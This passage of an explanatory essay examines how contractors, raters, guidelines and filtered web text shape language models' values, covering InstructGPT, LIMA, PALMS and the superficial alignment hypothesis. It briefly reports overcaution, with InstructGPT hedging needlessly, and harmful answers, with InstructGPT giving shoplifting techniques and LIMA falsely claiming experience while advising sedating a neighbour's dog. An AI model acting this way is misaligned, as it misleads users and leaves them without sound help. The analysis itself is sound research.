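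One explanation is that the raters did exactly as the instructions asked, and copying was the easiest way to be accurate. But the raters also preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human summary, 97% and 89% of the time. The researchers, however, found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's shorter account, offers a second explanation. Raters want to work quickly, and looking for copied sentences is a very quick way to choose a summary. Ziegler and colleagues didn't time the raters or ask how they chose, so this is a guess, but it explains why raters preferred copies to good human summaries, which the first explanation doesn't.

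Quality control did not catch the problem in time. The researchers needed each batch of ratings within about half an hour to keep training going, which left little time for checks, and they often noticed a fall in quality only after training had finished. They agreed with Scale's raters on 46% of the Reddit comparisons, which is less alarming than it sounds because they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time and chance would give 25%. Asking the raters whether they liked the final model would not have revealed the problem either, because they did like it.

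OpenAI changed its methods in later projects. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters and researchers agreed on about 73% of comparisons between two summaries, against 50% expected by chance. The guidelines for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) made coverage one of three main criteria, so a summary lost marks for leaving out something important. Workers often received detailed feedback on their tasks from a second worker and could respond to it.

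### Paying for what the client can check

Economists call the general form of this the multitasking problem. If a client rewards only some qualities of a job, workers will move their effort to those.

Suppose a contractor has ten minutes to answer the man who wonders whether to warn his friend about her café. The client pays a bonus of B dollars if the reply passes review, and the reviewer looks only at tone and format. If the contractor spends t minutes on these, the chance of passing is 1 − e^(−t/2). The rest of the time goes into working out what the man should actually do, which the reviewer can't assess but which gives the contractor some satisfaction, worth 10 cents a minute. The contractor will keep polishing until another minute of it is worth no more than a minute of thought:

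(B/2) × e^(−t/2) = 0.10

With a $2 bonus, that point comes after 4.6 minutes, which leaves 5.4 minutes for thought. With a $4 bonus, it comes after 6 minutes, which leaves 4. The chance of passing rises from 90% to 95%, so the client may well conclude that higher pay has improved the replies, even though the contractor has thought less about the advice.

The client could try to check the judgment as well as the format. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how hard this is for people who compare two replies. In their model, a rater considers a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company can't observe η, but it can have an expert judge some of the same pairs and see whether the two agree. The probability that a rater's choice passes this check is

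P(pass) = (1 + cη)/2

where c measures how much the check reveals. For a single pair, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first reply and q is the probability that the expert does. If one reply is plainly better, so that p and q are both 0.95, then c is 0.81. A careful rater passes about 90% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, and the company can soon tell them apart. If opinion is divided and p and q are both 0.6, c is only 0.04. The careful rater then passes 52% of the time, barely more often than the coin-flipper. When Liu and colleagues applied their analysis to four public preference datasets, three contained so many close calls that an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 choices per rater to judge a rater's care reliably, even on optimistic assumptions.

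Their alternative is to show raters some of the same pairs twice and check whether they make the same choice both times. This doesn't require the rater and the expert to have the same taste, and c stays close to 1 if careful raters are consistent.

The second half of *How Humans Help LLMs* concerns pay. The rater chooses η to maximize the value of the payment minus the cost of the effort, and the company chooses a payment rule to maximize the value of the data minus what it pays. The benchmark is what the company would gain if it could see η directly. With n checked choices per rater, the company falls short of that benchmark by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

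- 1/√(n log n) if it pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass an overall test
- 1/n if it pays in proportion to the share of checks passed

Checking four times as many choices cuts the first shortfall to a little under half its size and the second to a quarter. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n. The shortfall exists because a careful rater can fail through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that. If raters cared only about their average earnings, proportional pay would remove it.

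The model assumes that care is a single quantity and that careless raters choose at random, so it leaves out the multitasking problem. A rater who always picks the summary with copied sentences would make the same choice both times, pass every consistency check, and receive full pay under a proportional scheme.

The formula for c implies that an expert's check is weakest on questions of value, because thoughtful people disagree about them, which puts p close to one half. These are also the questions on which a client most needs to know whether the worker thought. People agree more easily on tone and format.

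### Time limits and unclear standards

Conditions in 2025 appear to have a similar effect. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union produced the report with TechEquity, a campaign group, and a larger union. It represents some of these workers and wants better conditions for them. It recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The respondents did a mixture of jobs, from rating search results to writing prompts, so the survey's percentages don't describe demonstration writers in particular.

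Of the respondents, 69% had to keep to an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Another had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text, and on some projects went unpaid if the timer ran out. While 14% thought the criteria for staying in good standing were completely clear, 36% found them very unclear. A former worker for the platform Outlier recalled that managers answered complaints about unfair marks by calling the work "a numbers game" and recommending that workers do more tasks to raise their average.

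AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not examine what these people wrote, so the evidence that hurrying made their text worse comes from the workers' own accounts. Unlike the contractor in the constructed example, workers who don't know what the reviewer checks can't tailor their text to it. They might take more care over everything, but with a timer running, they seem more likely to stay close to whatever had passed before. Some workers save time by having a chatbot write the text.

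### From captions to opinions

These workers wrote captions and quiz questions or compared summaries. None of them gave an opinion about how to live, so any conclusion about values is an inference.

Under guidelines like OpenAssistant's, a reviewer can see in seconds whether a reply to the café question is polite and mentions two viewpoints. It is much harder to judge whether the reply is good advice for this man. A contractor with a time limit will therefore plausibly settle on wording that always passes. "Some people value honesty, while others prefer to offer support" fits a question about a friend's café, a sister's fiancé or a colleague's novel, just as "sleeping" contradicts almost any photograph. If the guidelines include a sample reply of that shape, the results of Parmar and colleagues suggest that many contractors will reproduce it. Each reply may be reasonable, as each SNLI caption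 was, but a model trained on thousands of them would still learn that people hardly ever tell a friend what they think.

There is better evidence for this kind of effect from instructions than from pay. When Parmar and colleagues removed the examples from two sets of instructions, the pattern weakened, but none of these studies varied pay while keeping the instructions the same.

There are also reasons to expect less of this in moral advice than in captions. Contractors may care more about friendship than about whether a dog is on a couch, and give the question more thought than the client pays for. In the constructed example, if a minute of thought were worth 50 cents to the contractor instead of 10, the $2 bonus would buy only 1.4 minutes of polishing. Some clients also pay far more than clients on Mechanical Turk do, and have reviewers read the replies closely.

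A client could test for the problem with a version of the SNLI experiment. The client would separate a set of contractors' replies from their questions, delete the names and other details that reveal the subject, and ask a reader to match each reply to its question. If the reader did little better than chance, the contractors would have been writing advice that fits anyone.

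## The contractors who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations

OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT to write and rank replies to almost anything a customer might ask a language model, including requests for opinions and moral judgments. This was a much broader job than writing captions or comparing summaries. The researchers described how they chose the contractors and published parts of the instructions, so we can work out roughly whose values went into the replies.

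### A screening test for shared judgment

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI found its team of about 40 through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Candidates therefore took a test with four parts:

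- They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political passages, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
- They ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers again checked for agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

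The last part was a substitute for demographic hiring criteria, which OpenAI could not legally use to choose contractors. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average mark of 6 on the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively.

Candidates scored well on most of this test by judging text as the researchers did. Someone who thought the researchers too squeamish about political arguments would have scored badly, even if many other people agreed. So even before the contractors read any instructions, their preferences were not independent of OpenAI's.

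This kind of selection can mislead a learner even if every contractor writes sincerely. Suppose half the applicants prize tact and half prize candour, and that 90% of the first group pass the test but only 30% of the second. Three quarters of the people hired will then prize tact. Even if they all answered the café question exactly as they would answer a friend, their replies would make tact look more popular than it is.

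### What they wrote

InstructGPT's training prompts came partly from the contractors and partly from customers of OpenAI's API, a service through which programmers and businesses send text to its models. The proportions changed between training stages.

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
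| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote the demonstrations and 89% of the prompts that the demonstrations answered. Sometimes they could make up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. At other times they worked from the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. They also wrote instructions with several worked examples, such as a request to label the sentiment of tweets, followed by tweets with their labels. The researchers turned each of these into several training prompts by varying the examples, so the contractors' 11,295 prompts contain far fewer separate ideas.

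Most of the demonstrations were very short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts the contractors wrote themselves and 39 for customers' prompts. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it, and the contractor wrote one about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. Another asked for a good and a bad trend from a news report on American employment. The contractor answered that jobless claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, although the report gave the earlier figure as 866,000. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the whole demonstration as the ideal answer, including errors like this one.

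Few of the prompts raised moral questions directly. The contractors marked 8.6% of the SFT training prompts as requesting opinionated content but only 0.3% as requesting a moral judgment. They didn't check every prompt for every category, but if the 0.3% holds for the whole set, about 38 prompts asked for a moral judgment, or roughly one per contractor. For the reward model's training prompts, the share was 1.1%, which would be about 365 prompts, each with several replies to rank. Sensitive content was also rarer in the demonstration data, at 0.9% of prompts compared with 6.9% in the reward model's data.

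InstructGPT can't have learned much about friendship or honesty from 38 explicit moral judgments. It probably learned more from how the contractors wrote thousands of ordinary replies, and from the rankings, where difficult subjects came up more often.

### Two orders of priority

The researchers revised the instructions as the project went on. While the contractors were producing training data, the researchers told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases.

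The published excerpts come from the evaluation instructions. For helpfulness, raters were to favour replies that answered the question the user meant to ask, and not to assume that "football" meant the American game. Harmlessness included treating people kindly and not giving bad real-world advice. Raters could prefer a much more helpful reply that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy, loan applications and legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which reply they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

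Under that last rule, raters give their own preference, but only about customer service. A rater might want a brother to say bluntly that the café will fail, yet find the same bluntness rude from an assistant. The rater would then be sincere in choosing the gentler reply, but a learner would be wrong to conclude that the rater values gentleness between friends.

When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT replied with a paragraph of techniques, whereas GPT-3 only added more questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave this answer even though the contractors had passed a test of their sensitivity to harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues attribute it to the priority they gave helpfulness in the training data.

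The researchers also measured how the models responded to a request for offensive language. They gave each model the beginnings of sentences, sometimes with an instruction to be respectful or to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier then scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. For the largest models, the average scores were:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | After demonstrations only | Finished InstructGPT |
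|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The model trained only on demonstrations scored lower for toxicity than GPT-3 in every row, even when instructed to be offensive. The finished model scored much higher than either when given that instruction. Perhaps the demonstrations made the model milder in general, while the later training taught it to do what the user asked, harmful or not. The smaller differences could be noise, and a classifier's toxicity score is a crude measure of values. But the contractors' own taste for offensive language is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.256 to 0.400, since OpenAI had selected them partly for their ability to notice such language.

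### Nineteen answers to a survey

OpenAI sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them answered. About three quarters were under 35, and there were roughly as many men as women. All but two had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the group and Americans 17%. The other nationalities, with one respondent each, were Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean.

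These percentages describe very few people. The 22% who were Filipino, for example, were four respondents. About 21 contractors are missing from the survey, so the Filipino share of the whole team could have been anywhere from 10% to just over 60%. Still, the survey makes it very unlikely that the team resembled the population of any one country, or OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues say that it did not represent everyone their models would affect.

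The same people described the work much more favorably than the American data workers surveyed by the Alphabet Workers Union. All 19 agreed that the instructions were clear. Seventeen thought the pay was fair, and the other two did not disagree. Six found the work repetitive. Their client ran the survey, which may have discouraged criticism. Unhappy colleagues may also have ignored it, while unhappy workers may have been especially keen to answer the union's. Still, hurry and confusion are less likely to explain what InstructGPT learned than what a model learns from people working against a timer. The researchers kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with contractors who did the work full-time.

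### How often the raters agreed

When two contractors from the training team compared the same replies, they agreed 72.6% of the time. This average could hide very different patterns of disagreement. Ignoring ties, suppose every comparison has a more popular reply, which each rater picks with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 72.6% when p is about 0.84. But raters would agree almost exactly as often if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 55%. In the first case, a reward model trained on their choices would learn a majority taste that most raters share on every question. In the second, it would have no majority to learn from on more than half of them, and those might well include the moral questions.

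To find out whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it, the researchers hired more raters from the same two companies, without a screening test. These held-out raters, who produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the original team. Their comparisons may have been easier, because the evaluation compared InstructGPT with the much less helpful GPT-3, while much of the training team's work involved replies from similar models.

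The researchers also divided the training team's comparisons into five groups by rater, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was about 70% to 72% whether or not the rater's group was in the training data. The reward models had therefore learned something more general than a few individuals' habits, unlike the models that Geva and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA.

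Both tests drew on people the same companies could supply. GPT-3 also often failed to attempt the task, so people could prefer InstructGPT whatever their views on friendship or politics. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Whose values a demonstration carries

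Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves. They don't claim to have trained it on human values in general, and they distinguish several sources of influence.

The contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the replies. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers decided what most of the later prompts were about, and their interests could differ from those of the people using their products. A company might want a model that keeps people on its site as long as possible, while its users would rather finish and leave. The contractors usually couldn't see where a reply would appear, so they couldn't tell whether those interests differed. The customers also weren't typical of the people language models might affect.

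In one example from the evaluation instructions, a user asks, "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" The instructions rule out answering that it's not totally clear, and tell raters to prefer a reply that refutes the premise. Suppose a contractor following the same rule writes, "She didn't. Hillary Clinton has never served time in prison." The user supplied the subject and the false assumption, the researchers decided that correcting a user matters more than avoiding an awkward moment, and the contractor chose the wording, including how curt to be. Contractors who admire Clinton would write much the same reply as those who loathe her, so it reveals almost nothing about their politics.

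If the user had asked whether Clinton *should* have gone to jail, the rule about false premises would not have determined the answer. The contractor could have argued for one side, described both, or asked the researchers what they wanted. A demonstration therefore reflects more of the contractor's own values, and less of the client's, when the instructions don't cover the question.

InstructGPT still sometimes accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises. If they are right, the people who wrote the prompts affected this behaviour more than the people who made the rule, because the prompt writers seldom asked such questions.

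The model's excessive hedging seems to have the opposite origin. When someone asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers had instructed contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. They suspect that contractors therefore favoured replies that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. The hedging may reflect the contractors' instructions, though someone who saw only the finished model might attribute it to their timidity.

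Both explanations are only suspicions, because the researchers did not retrain the model with different prompts or instructions. They say the exact effect of instructions on contractors' data, and then on the model, needs more study. Later research has measured how models' opinions shift after this kind of training, but the shifts alone aren't enough to separate the client's influence from the contractors'.

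### From short answers to long checklists

Since 2022, the amount of example text has grown far beyond what a team of 40 could write. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), the English original of the 凤凰网 feature about Mercor, reports that each task on Katya's first project took several hours. If each example took three hours at $45 an hour, the rate that first drew her to Mercor, the 12,725 examples in InstructGPT's SFT training set would cost about $1.7 million in wages. The 2.1 million SFT examples for the open model Olmo 3 would cost more than $280 million. Even a rich company has good reason to let a model write most of its examples, as developers now generally do.

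People still do much of the work. Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The many workers Dzieza interviewed handled different stages of production. Some write rubrics, which are checklists of what makes a good reply, and others grade the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. Others write the "golden output", the ideal answer that satisfies the rubric, or a "reasoning trace", which explains every step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. A reasoning trace is a stranger kind of demonstration than the sentence about Margaret and Tom, because the contractor has to invent the chatbot's thoughts as well as its reply.

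Dzieza writes that the older method of training models on people's grades produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, except in programming, where a computer can check whether code works. Most professional work has no such test, so AI companies began paying specialists to write rubrics, detailed criteria that could serve as one.

A rubric can apply a contractor's judgment to many more replies than a demonstration can. Suppose a rubric for the café question gives three points for a clear recommendation, two for acknowledging the man's worry, and five for presenting more than one viewpoint. A reply that kindly tells him to speak up today earns five points out of ten. A reply that sympathizes and gives two viewpoints but no recommendation earns seven. If developers use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the model can produce thousands of its own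 replies, and the training will favour even-handedness over advice each time. The model can therefore learn to be evasive even if no contractor wrote an evasive answer.

Some training text now mixes human and machine authorship step by step. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform on which mathematicians set problems for a model and read its reasoning. When the model goes wrong, the mathematician marks the first mistaken line and writes a correct one, and the model continues from there. A fully correct solution typically takes as many as three or four corrections. Other mathematicians must approve each problem and its answer. The finished trace contains a few human lines among many machine-written ones, so labelling it simply "human" or "machine-written" would be misleading.

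Companies also want experts because ordinary questions no longer challenge the best models. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that OpenAI and Anthropic have put more effort into learning from specialists and into imitation apps where models can practise. Mercor often wants contractors to find requests that make a model fail before they write the rubric. One retail expert had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She eventually asked chatbots how to stump them, although data companies forbid such help. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for using AI.

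These contractors are much further from the client than InstructGPT's were. Like Katya, they usually don't know whose model they are training, and according to Dzieza they aren't allowed to name the client even if they find out. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, complained that when he asked for guidance, managers might send a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment", and might then dismiss him for judging wrongly. The work is also less stable. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recalls being hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. A contractor in that position has to guess what an unknown client values, and is likely to guess cautiously.

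### Reviewing real conversations

OpenAI still pays people to judge ChatGPT's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and criticize several replies from the chatbot. Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review to improve its models.

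InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from programmers and businesses testing an API. Prompts now come mainly from members of the public using ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users. Some asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written, so they evidently did not expect a contractor to read it. OpenAI withholds usernames and filters the conversations for personal information, but acknowledges that the filter misses some.

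Reviewers can also know more about the user than InstructGPT's contractors did. Their screen sometimes includes a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. This could help them better judge personal advice. If the man with the worrying friend had asked last month how to get back money he had lent her, a reviewer might see that his doubts about the café were not entirely about her welfare.

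The client's preferences are still prominent, but they have shifted towards the chatbot's personality. One guide describes an excellent reply as accurate, helpful and "appropriately warm", and other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human-like. A reviewer given the café question would therefore consider whether ChatGPT was warm enough to the man without simply telling him he was right. The reviewer would summarise the man's request and critique the replies, but might never write down what the man should do.

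## LIMA: forum answers filtered to sound like an assistant

OpenAI hired people to write InstructGPT's demonstrations. For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues instead found most of their training set on the web, by looking for people who already wrote the way an assistant should. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on only 1,000 examples, without preference tuning. Developers now train on far more, so LIMA's method is mainly of historical interest. The dataset is still unusual because it combines naturally occurring text with replies that the researchers wrote for the model.

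| Source of the replies | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit | 150 | 274 |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing task collection | 50 | 92 |

The researchers wrote a fifth of the replies but only about a tenth of the reply text. About half of the text came from wikiHow, a site of long how-to guides that anyone can contribute to. They took only stories from Reddit and picked them by hand, because voters there often prefer a joke to a serious answer.

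The researchers wrote to a specification, although nobody had hired them as contractors. They aimed for a uniform tone that suited a helpful assistant, and often began by acknowledging the question. One prompt is from someone who will soon present their first paper at a conference and is afraid of being alone there. The researcher who answered acknowledged that a first conference can be bewildering, listed some tips, and ended by assuring the person that people who start conversations are almost always met with a big smile. In early tests, this consistent format generally improved the model.

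### What the filters remove

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities, including Stack Overflow. Zhou and colleagues took high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept only the top answer to each, provided that it had a score of at least 10. They then automatically discarded answers that

- had fewer than 1,200 characters or more than 4,096
- used the first person ("I", "my")
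- referred to other answers, with phrases such as "as mentioned"

Suppose a forum user answers the café question: "As mentioned in the other answer, she'll be hurt, but that's no reason to wait. Tell her before she signs the lease. I kept quiet when my brother opened a restaurant, and he lost the house." The answer fails all three tests. It is about 1,000 characters too short, and the writer mentions their own life and disagrees with another answer.

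The filters reject whole answers rather than editing them, so they remove the advice to speak up along with the mention of the brother. To pass, the answer would have needed to be much longer and impersonal, perhaps saying that "many people who stay silent in this situation regret it when the business fails". That sentence gives the same advice, but it turns one man's experience into an unsupported general claim.

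Keeping only the top answer also removes evidence of disagreement. If 60 voters favour a tactful answer and 40 favour a blunt one, only the tactful answer enters the dataset. If voters split the same way on a hundred such questions, the training data would contain a hundred tactful answers and no blunt ones.

The filters match words such as "I" and "my", so they remove first-person phrasing more reliably than they remove opinions. A long, impersonal answer saying that friends must always tell each other the truth could still pass. One published mathematics example contains the phrase "as we saw", evidently because the filters don't check for "we".

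The surviving answers are still organic text, but the researchers chose them to fit a specification, just as contractors write replies to fit guidelines. They also changed the usual opening of wikiHow's guides from "This article" to "The following answer". The 1,000 training examples include advice that people gave on forums, but very little of it sounds like a forum post.

### How well it worked

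Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other models available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's reply as good or better in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA did well for a model trained on so few examples. It also usually did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples.

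Zhou and colleagues asked workers to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and to choose the answer that best satisfied their question, so the comparison measures usefulness. The researchers did not measure how often LIMA's replies took each stance, so the comparison can't show whether those replies became more neutral or more conventional than the base model's.

To find out which features of the data mattered, the researchers trained a smaller LLaMA model on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. The unfiltered set lacked both the quality filter and the style filters, so it is unclear how much of the difference, if any, came from removing the first person. The scores also partly reflect how much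 a reply looked like an assistant's, because the grading scale's description of the top mark mentions headings, bullet points and numbered lists.

The filtered Stack Exchange answers also did better than wikiHow's guides. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange's prompts, since every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something, but they acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. For example, wikiHow's replies are more than three times as long. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

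### Thirteen refusals

The researchers' own examples included 13 prompts that were toxic or malicious to some degree, with replies that refused at least part of the request and explained why. LIMA later responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 out of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed to the 80%. The polite tone of the other 987 might have helped, or LLaMA might already have handled many of the prompts safely. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) compared two smaller models from the Llama 2 family with versions tuned on LIMA's approach. The rate of unsafe replies to a set of openly harmful requests rose from 66% to 84% for one model and from 80% to 82% for the other. These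 were different base models and probably harder prompts, so the results don't contradict LIMA's. They suggest that 13 refusals among 1,000 examples can't be relied on to make a model safe, and that learning to answer helpfully may make a model more willing to answer all requests, including harmful ones.

In one of its failures, LIMA described an experience that a model could not have had. A user with a sleepless baby wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. LIMA began its reply, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before", and went on to explain how to give it. The sentence sounds like a pet owner on a forum, which is the kind of answer the first-person filter was meant to exclude. LLaMA's original training data presumably contained many such answers, and training on 1,000 examples did not fully remove their style from the model's replies.

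### OpenAI's eighty texts

Two years before LIMA, OpenAI tried to change a model's values with even fewer examples. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote the position a model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective.

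The researchers then wrote 80 questions and paid a professional writer to answer them. Seventy covered broad topics such as history, technology and government policy, and ten targeted subjects on which the model had done badly. For these ten, they gave the writer an outline of what to say. The outline for "What would make me more likeable?" said that likeability depends on human preferences, and the answer began "Each person likes different things."

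The guidelines for paid writers called for an encyclopedic style without the first person, personal experience, anecdotes, feelings or subjectivity. LIMA's filters later removed much of the same kind of material from forum answers. The guidelines also encouraged writers to use snippets from Wikipedia, so the commissioned answers may contain some naturally occurring text.

According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the 80 texts came to about 120 kilobytes, while GPT-3 had trained on 570 gigabytes, nearly five million times as much. To test the effect, the researchers asked 40 new questions and took three replies to each from every model. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched OpenAI's position. These are the average ratings for the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

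| Subject | Base model | After the 80 texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

The four largest gains came on subjects where OpenAI's position mostly called for restraint: beauty is subjective, a doctor should make the diagnosis, the model should be nonpartisan, and couples should set their own standards. The four smallest came on subjects where OpenAI firmly opposed something. Perhaps an encyclopedic style naturally produces restraint, whereas condemning terrorism requires a more definite stance. But eight subjects are too few to establish this, and the ten targeted questions may have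 covered some subjects better than others.

A higher rating means closer agreement with OpenAI, not necessarily a better answer. When the researchers asked who the most beautiful person is, the base model described an old man with children and grandchildren, near the end of his life and still "healthy, wealthy and wise". The fine-tuned model replied, "It depends on who you ask", and listed what different people believe. The second answer is clearly better by OpenAI's standard, but only the first expresses an idea of beauty.

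As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched in length to the 80 texts. These models matched OpenAI's positions less well than the models trained on the 80 texts, so training on well-edited prose doesn't fully explain the improvement. But the passages weren't answers to questions. One reported a rise in interest rates, and another described the threat that bird's nest soup poses to swiftlets. We therefore can't tell from this control how much of the improvement came from learning OpenAI's positions and how much from learning to answer questions in a careful tone. The researchers suggest comparing with a dataset that expresses the opposite values, which would be much more informative.

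The result is still surprising, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the 80 in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model extrapolated from similar text in GPT-3's original training data. The effect was also greater in larger models. Both observations suggest that the professional writer pointed the model towards something it had already learned.

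### Selecting a voice

Zhou and colleagues developed a similar idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities as a base model, and that later training teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. As further evidence, they found that the share of excellent replies LIMA gave in conversations rose from 45% to 76% after they added 30 conversations to its training set.

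A made-up example shows how a few demonstrations could have so much influence. Suppose a base model has learned 1,000 equally common voices from the web, one of which is an impersonal adviser who always sees both sides, and each demonstration is five times as probable in the adviser's voice as in any other. The odds that the demonstrations come from the adviser start at 1 to 999, and each demonstration multiplies them by five. After five demonstrations the odds are about 3 to 1 in the adviser's favour, and after ten they are almost 10,000 to 1. If nobody on the web had written like the adviser, the odds would start at zero and no number of demonstrations could raise them.

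SFT doesn't calculate such odds, so this is only an analogy. But it suggests that if impersonal advisers on the web also tend to recommend patience with friends, ten demonstrations about housing policy could make the model's advice about the café more patient. The contractors would have changed the model's values without writing about friendship, and the content of the new advice would come from organic text.

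### How much is superficial?

Whether the hypothesis is true depends partly on what "superficial" means. Chen and colleagues count a change as superficial if it can be made by adjusting only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They adjusted this layer in base versions of Llama 2 to imitate the chat versions, which had gone through full post-training. The adjustment removed unsafe replies on their tests as completely as post-training had. It recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics, on average, and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness.

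The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, and the last layer could reproduce nearly all of that early difference. A refusal may therefore depend largely on how a reply begins. This supports the hypothesis for refusals, but refusing to help with a crime is a small part of a model's values, and the experiment didn't include any contested moral questions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure superficiality by the amount of information it takes to adapt a model:

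C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

Here θ is the model, T is a task, δ is the score to reach, and P is a program that can use the model but must itself contain any examples, instructions or extra weights it needs. If the shortest program that reaches δ is very short, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

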